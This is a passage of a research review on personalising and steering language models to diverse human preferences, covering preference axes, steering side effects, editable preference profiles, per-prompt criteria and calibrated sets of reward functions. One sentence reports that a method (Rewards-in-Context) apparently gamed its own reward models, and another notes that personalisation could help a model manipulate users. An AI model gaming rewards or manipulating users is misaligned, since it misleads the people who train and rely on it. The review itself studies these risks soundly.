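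Thirty axes can require fewer than 70 comparisons. If 70% of people are at the middle level of each axis, 10% at each level next to it and 5% at each extreme, the minimum number of comparisons falls to about 44 on average. If the thirty axes depend on only three underlying tastes, it can fall to about seven. This reduction makes low-rank models appealing in practice, provided that people's preferences really do depend on a few tastes.

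Users could also describe what they want. Shenfeld and colleagues tested instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves, and had a language model judge the responses on the participants' behalf. Responses based on these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, compared with 77% for PReF after five comparisons. The gap might differ if people were the judges.

### Correlated axes don't move separately

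Once a system has estimated a user's position on the axes, it still has to steer the model there without changing anything else. This is difficult when attributes are correlated, because only part of each can vary while the other stays fixed. If two attributes' directions in a model's embedding have a cosine of 0.9, raising one while holding the other fixed requires moving the response 2.3 times as far as if the other were free to change. At 0.98, it requires moving the response five times as far, which is more likely to damage the text.

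Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this problem by asking language models to rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. If z₀ is the original's position, z* the one the user wants and ẑ the result, they split the error into two parts:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}.$$

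The symbol ∥ marks the part of the error along the requested change, and ⊥ marks the part at right angles to it. Suppose a user asks for a text that is 0.4 harder to read and equally formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. Miscalibration is then 0.1/0.4, or 25%, and side effects are 0.3/0.42, or 71%.

The best model's median for side effects was 72%, so in a typical rewrite the unrequested changes were about as large as the requested ones. Larger and newer models were better at changing an attribute by the right amount, but they had nearly as many side effects. When told to make text harder, with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal too. Its total error was 0.40 when it was told to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.54 when it was told to move them in opposite directions.

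Telling models not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.03.

Training worked better. Chang and colleagues trained a small model on reading difficulty and formality, which cut its average error from 0.30 to 0.12. Side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for requests for matching changes and barely fell, from 0.33 to 0.32, for requests for opposite changes. They interpret the almost complete closing of this gap as progress in separating the two attributes, although it closed mainly because side effects increased for matching changes.

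Values can be just as hard to separate. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten language models to express or reject values at different strengths. The models roughly followed prompts that combined similar values. But when told to reject two opposed values, such as conformity and hedonism, they often expressed only one of them much less. Rejecting both is logically possible, since a person can be both rebellious and disciplined.

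When the researchers set five values at once, the one with the strongest positive target largely determined the result. The values the models were supposed to reject mostly drifted towards neutral. A model given a detailed profile of someone's values may therefore express mainly the strongest one.

### Sixty-seven behaviours, about five controls

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models by adding a behaviour's direction to the models' activations as they generated responses. To look for side effects, the researchers had a language model score the responses on 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and refusal.

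Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while adding a random direction changed scores by about 0.007 points. One axis, from elaborate to terse, accounted for about 64% of the variance in these effects. By a measure similar to the effective rank, the effects had 4.6 to 4.9 dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after the data were shuffled.

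This count describes how models change under steering, not what people prefer. Without steering, the main axis accounted for only 9–10% of the variance in the same 67 behaviours. So people could have dozens of separate preferences about behaviours that this method can move in only about five main ways. The method does allow some finer control, since about half of the significant side effects remained when Ong and colleagues removed the main axis.

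The side effects often ran in only one direction. Where two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure of similarity can predict these asymmetries, and the best one explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. The cosine example explains why similar attributes are hard to separate, but a low cosine does not guarantee that steering one attribute will leave another unchanged.

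Side effects also depend on the model and the method. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that social behaviours and moral judgements shifted most, by more than 10% on the paper's measure in one model and about 5% in the others. Steering a model to refuse affected many other behaviours, while steering that successfully reduced false statements usually affected few.

### Qualities without an axis

A weighted reward protects only the qualities it includes, as Chang and colleagues showed by varying the reward in their training experiment. Rewarding the model only for changing the requested attribute by the right amount cut miscalibration from 0.99 to 0.54 but raised side effects from 0.15 to 0.37. Rewarding it only for avoiding side effects cut them to 0.03 but raised miscalibration to 1.46. Rewarding both cut miscalibration to 0.29 and left side effects nearly unchanged at 0.16.

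Giving an axis a weight of zero provides no more protection than leaving it out. If a user puts all the weight on helpfulness, nothing in the reward discourages harmful responses. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs and restricting them where necessary. For example, a developer could let users lower the weight on harmlessness to 0.3 but no lower. More generally, a model needs to protect more qualities than it lets users adjust.

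A quality can also suffer even if it has its own axis, when the reward model for it is poor. Lee and colleagues rescored responses from several trained models with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that it had learned to score well on its own reward models rather than to be helpful or harmless.

### Someone has to choose the axes

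Researchers can find axes in data without naming them, and a system can place someone on an unnamed axis by asking them to compare responses. But that person can't check their position on the axis or correct it by hand. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name their basis functions from the responses that scored highest and lowest on each, producing labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Names also help the model. When Lee and colleagues removed the objectives' descriptions from MAESTRO's prompt, leaving only the weights, the model covered less of the range at the extremes.

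Sorensen and colleagues point out that somebody also has to decide which attributes users may adjust, since few developers would offer a setting for hate speech, and that such decisions can be arbitrary. A setting for a broad attribute, such as "conservative" or "Buddhist", may give every conservative or Buddhist the same stereotype.

Developers already make some of these decisions in training. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 barely moved away from benevolence even when the prompt told them to reject it strongly, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way. A user who sets an axis to the same level on different companies' models could therefore get very different behaviour.

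## If many dimensions matter, what can steering rest on?

Thirty sliders would be too many for most people to set, and they would still miss any preference that nobody had thought to include. Language doesn't have this limit, because someone can ask a chatbot to explain a diagnosis "as you would to a nurse" without knowing which dimensions that involves. But people have to know what they want before they can ask for it, and PRISM participants' stated priorities barely helped predict their ratings. Developers could instead infer preferences from people's choices, describe them in words and let people correct the descriptions.

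### Inferences that people can edit

*From Weights to Words* introduces a method for doing this. It addresses a basic problem with learning from choices: two films differ in humour, pace, setting and much else, so a choice between them doesn't reveal which difference mattered. With 4,096 numbers in an embedding, countless sets of weights would explain the same twenty choices. The researchers therefore restrict the weights to a few named directions, which they find in five steps:

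1. They sample 100 pairs of options, from very similar to very different.
2. A language model, Qwen3-32B, gives five reasons why someone might choose each option in a pair, for a total of 1,000 reasons.
3. The same model merges the reasons into themes and condenses the themes into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its two ends.
4. The model compares pairs of options on each dimension, for example to say which film is funnier. A Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into scores.
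5. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts the scores.

With ten dimensions, ten numbers describe the difference between two options. If u_t holds these numbers for a person's choice t (chosen option minus rejected option), the method finds the weights θ that minimise

$$-\sum_t \ln\sigma(u_t\cdot\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

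The first term rewards weights that explain the choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards θ̄, a profile based on the person's corrections. λ and μ set the strength of the second and third terms.

Two preregistered experiments tested the method, each with ten dimensions. In one, 450 people decided which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. About a third in each experiment only made choices. The rest also saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Half of them could keep or remove each inference, and the other half could change its strength on a five-level scale.

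| Change to the method | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding people's decisions to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding people's changes to the strength of inferences | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the gains were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. But random directions are easy to beat, because ten of them would capture only about 0.24% of the variance in the embedding on average, while the named dimensions captured about 15%. The ten PCA axes with the most variance are a harder test. The named dimensions predicted choices about as well as these axes for films and better for dilemmas, despite capturing only about half as much variance. So naming the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. These comparisons don't show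 whether ten directions work better than the full embedding.

The benefit of editing is less certain, because it depends on how heavily the method weights the edits. The researchers chose the weighting after the experiment and tested it on participants whose data they had not used to choose it. With the settings used during the experiment, editing gained only 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 points for films. Edits helped less as the method saw more choices.

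In both experiments, people preferred summaries of their tastes that incorporated their edits. Even the group whose edits did not improve predictions about films had this preference, so people's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it is accurate. People may also correct some labels to flatter themselves. The low end of the "moral integrity" dimension describes compromising one's ethics for convenience or gain, so few people would leave "You downplay moral integrity" in their profile, regardless of what they had chosen.

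### What the 6% measures

The researchers also found 15 dimensions for AI responses, but they tested these only on the texts of 50 responses, not on people's choices. The dimensions captured 6% of the variance. This is the share of the squared length of the differences between all pairs of response embeddings that lies in the space spanned by the 15 directions. Fifteen random directions would capture about 0.4%.

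If the 50 responses answered different questions, much of the distance between them would come from their topics. An answer about tax and an answer about gardening are far apart, but no user has to choose between them. The film experiment also showed that named dimensions can predict choices well while capturing much less variance than the best unnamed axes. Named dimensions that capture little of the variance in AI responses might therefore still predict people's choices between them well.

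The list's 15 dimensions also describe fewer than 15 distinct qualities. On average, the other 14 dimensions could predict 46% of the variation in each one, compared with 10–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Someone who edited their preference for "practicality" would often be editing "actionability" as well.

### Criteria written for each prompt

Any fixed list will miss qualities that matter for only a few questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, collected separate criteria for each prompt. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

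After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or 15.4 per prompt. Some criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it include relevant Islamic context. The researchers therefore made a shorter version with only the highest-rated criteria that were compatible. About 95% of prompts in this version had four criteria.

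To test the criteria, 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response that met more of the criteria (weighted by importance in the full list) won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for a prompt, the full list of fifteen criteria per prompt put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the short list of four put 76% in the same order.

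The gap between 60% and 75% reflects disagreement between people. The two figures are consistent if about 70% of people typically agree on which response is better. In that case, even a list that always identified the response most people prefer would mispredict about 30% of individual choices.

The 75% may also be inflated. People ranked three responses to each prompt, one of which a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria. On the original responses, the full list matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs and the short list on 58%, even though the same people had written the criteria and ranked the responses.

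Four criteria per prompt still add up to nearly 3,900 for the whole dataset, and every new prompt needs its own criteria. A language model could generate them, but they would be guesses about what users want.

The full list is more useful for steering because it preserves disagreements. Someone who rejects a criterion can lower its weight and see how the scores change. The short list mostly settles disagreements in favour of the majority. For example, in one prompt a parent asked for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One of the four criteria requires the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Another requires it to stay neutral and avoid personal opinions. A response written for a conservative religious parent would fail the first, and it is hard for any response to meet both fully.

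Choosing the scoring rule also involves judgement. In the full list, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. One person's own criterion, rated 10, therefore counts as much as one that sixteen people rated 5 on average. This protects unusual preferences, but it also gives a single careless participant a lot of influence. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on such scores might learn to write long answers that address the criteria only superficially.

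General principles can cover new prompts. In the project that supplied CoVal's prompts, OpenAI turned the views of more than 1,000 people into proposed changes to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants' preferences often matched the existing document. This process gives the public some influence over the models' default behaviour, but it doesn't adapt the models to individuals. A principle also needs more interpretation than a specific criterion. "Present both sides" could apply to thousands of prompts, and someone still has to decide whether it applies to a question about vaccines.

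### A few reward functions for a whole population

A developer can also avoid describing preferences altogether and train a small set of models that together reflect a population's disagreements. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a standard for such sets. A set of reward functions is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that prefer A equals the share of people who do. If 70% of people prefer the bulleted version of an answer, so should 70% of the reward functions. The error is the average squared gap between the two shares:

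$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big],$$

where p̂ is the share of reward functions that prefer A and p* the share of people.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set is enough. Pick k people at random and give each one a reward function that matches their preferences exactly. The number of these people who prefer A follows a binomial distribution, so for any pair the expected squared gap is

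$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

This holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over all pairs. At least one group of k people must do as well as the average group, so some set of k reward functions has an error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward functions, the error is at most 0.01, or a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points. With 100, the typical gap is at most 5 points.

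The number of axes doesn't appear in the proof. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly sampled people is about as accurate on each of fifty questions as it would be on one.

But matching a population is much easier than matching the individuals in it. Suppose preferences vary along 30 axes, people are evenly and independently split on each, and everyone cares about them all equally. That allows more than a billion combinations of tastes. Two reward functions with opposite tastes on every axis would together still reproduce the 50–50 split on any pair of responses that differ along one axis. Yet the average person would agree with whichever function fits them better on only about 17 of the 30 axes.

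A calibrated set of reward functions may not include one that matches anyone's actual tastes. Suppose half the population wants short, formal answers and half wants long, informal ones. A set with one reward function for short, informal answers and another for long, formal ones would give the same 50–50 splits but fully suit nobody. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that choices from anonymous raters can't distinguish between such populations.

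*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, similarly separates the evidence needed for different goals. To show that a model matches a population, researchers compare its range of responses with the population's. To show that it is steerable, they have to test whether it follows a particular preference faithfully. Pairwise calibration is evidence only that a model matches a population.

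The number of models rises quickly if everyone needs a good match. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, developed PALM, an algorithm that builds a set containing a nearly optimal model for every possible weighting of d objectives. It relies on the fact that a model trained for one weighting also works well for similar ones. The size of the set is at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1},$$

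where smaller values of μ and α require closer matches. If μ is 0.1 and α is 0.01, each additional objective multiplies this limit by more than 270. That is the worst case, because PALM skips weightings that existing models already cover and then removes redundant models. Kim and colleagues also adapt it to people who put most of their weight on a few objectives, which makes larger numbers of objectives manageable.

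### How well small sets work

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues trained the models one at a time, each on the errors left by the previous ones. They used four datasets in which several judges had compared each pair of responses. Sets of two to four models matched the share of judges who preferred each response better than any single reward function that always picks a winner. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

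This is a low bar for some of the datasets. In one, the average majority was 63%. On a pair with that split, a single function is wrong by at least 37 points, because it can only predict 0% or 100%. Two functions that always disagreed would predict 50% and be wrong by only 13 points, without learning anything. The result is more impressive for the dataset of Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84% and two such functions would do worse than a single function.

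Calibration also treats careless answers as real disagreement. If all the judges chose answers by tossing coins, a well-calibrated set would contain reward functions that disagreed about every pair, and a developer might offer users a choice between them.

Calibration can also miss rare needs. If one person in fifty can't use tables because they rely on a screen reader, a random group of 25 people has a 60% chance of including nobody with this need. Leaving them out would barely change the calibration error, because the group would be off by only two percentage points on pairs where one response has a table. Like ranking axes by variance, calibration gives developers little reason to protect a small minority, however serious its needs are.

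A small set of models does make it easier for users to choose. Picking one of 25 models takes at least five comparisons, regardless of how many dimensions they differ on. Kim and colleagues point out that setting weights directly can be misleading. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness might set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, then find that the model doesn't behave as they intended. With a few models to choose from, they could compare responses instead.

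Other researchers build such sets from models that represent groups of people. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) combines language-model agents into a compact set that reflects a survey population. But a model may not represent its group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticizes an earlier method, which combined models of different communities, for assuming that each model represents its community. It calls this assumption strong and difficult to test.

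### What a developer can check

A developer with 25 models can test each one for harmful responses before release, but can't test every instruction that users might write. Kim and colleagues give the cost of human review as a reason to keep sets small. However, a reward function learned from choices doesn't come with an explanation of what it rewards, so developers have to infer this from its behaviour.

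Named dimensions and written criteria are easier to read, but what they mean in practice depends on a language model. In *From Weights to Words*, the same model proposed the reasons, named the dimensions and scored the options. If it tended to score formal writing as better structured, someone who asked for more structure would also get more formality, which the label doesn't mention. The researchers acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the model's biases, and they did not compare the dimensions with an independent list. In CoVal, language models also removed criteria that they classified as unclear or too subjective. Some of those criteria might have expressed real preferences that were hard to put into words.

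### Adapting format but not politics

Developers can choose which of the preferences they measure to personalise. Movva and colleagues suggest finding the features on which people differ, deciding which are safe to personalise, and collecting data only on those. They used this approach to personalise only the choice between paragraphs and lists, which produced a small gain. With few examples per person, the gain was larger when they chose conversations in which the responses differed most in format. They accept that personalising everything might predict choices better, but consider such methods opaque and riskier.

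Their main worry is that a chatbot that learns someone's politics from their choices could gradually stop showing them opposing arguments, creating an echo chamber. Mistakes about format are also easier to notice. A user can see that an answer is in bullet points and ask for prose, but may never find out that it left out an argument. Halpern and colleagues have a similar concern, and they prefer small sets of reward functions partly to avoid tailoring models too closely to individuals.

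Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should adapt to individual users. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a model trained on the combined data will favour directness and serve the minority badly. Gârbacea recognises that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their current values or help a model manipulate them, and proposes personalising within safety limits that apply to everyone.

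A good argument for this position is that giving every user the same answers still favours some values over others. Zhang and colleagues found that the English answers of 21 models almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Personalising only format would still give a traditional user answers that lean towards those values.

Style can also be hard to separate from values. Gârbacea notes that someone who likes answers to acknowledge uncertainty may see intellectual humility as a virtue. A chatbot that adapted to this preference could sound more confident to some users than to others about the same medical evidence, so a developer would need to adjust the tone without changing the stated level of certainty.

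The evidence for personalising values automatically is weak. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting the headline a particular author would write. Those tasks reward imitating someone's past writing, which is different from predicting which AI response they would choose. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues' small gain came from personalising format, and the broader personal weights that Eldagla and colleagues learned from people's choices did not improve predictions. A developer who inferred users' politics would therefore risk creating echo chambers for little demonstrated benefit. That objection doesn't apply when a user asks for a religious or conservative perspective, because the chatbot doesn't have to guess and the user knows the answer takes a particular view.
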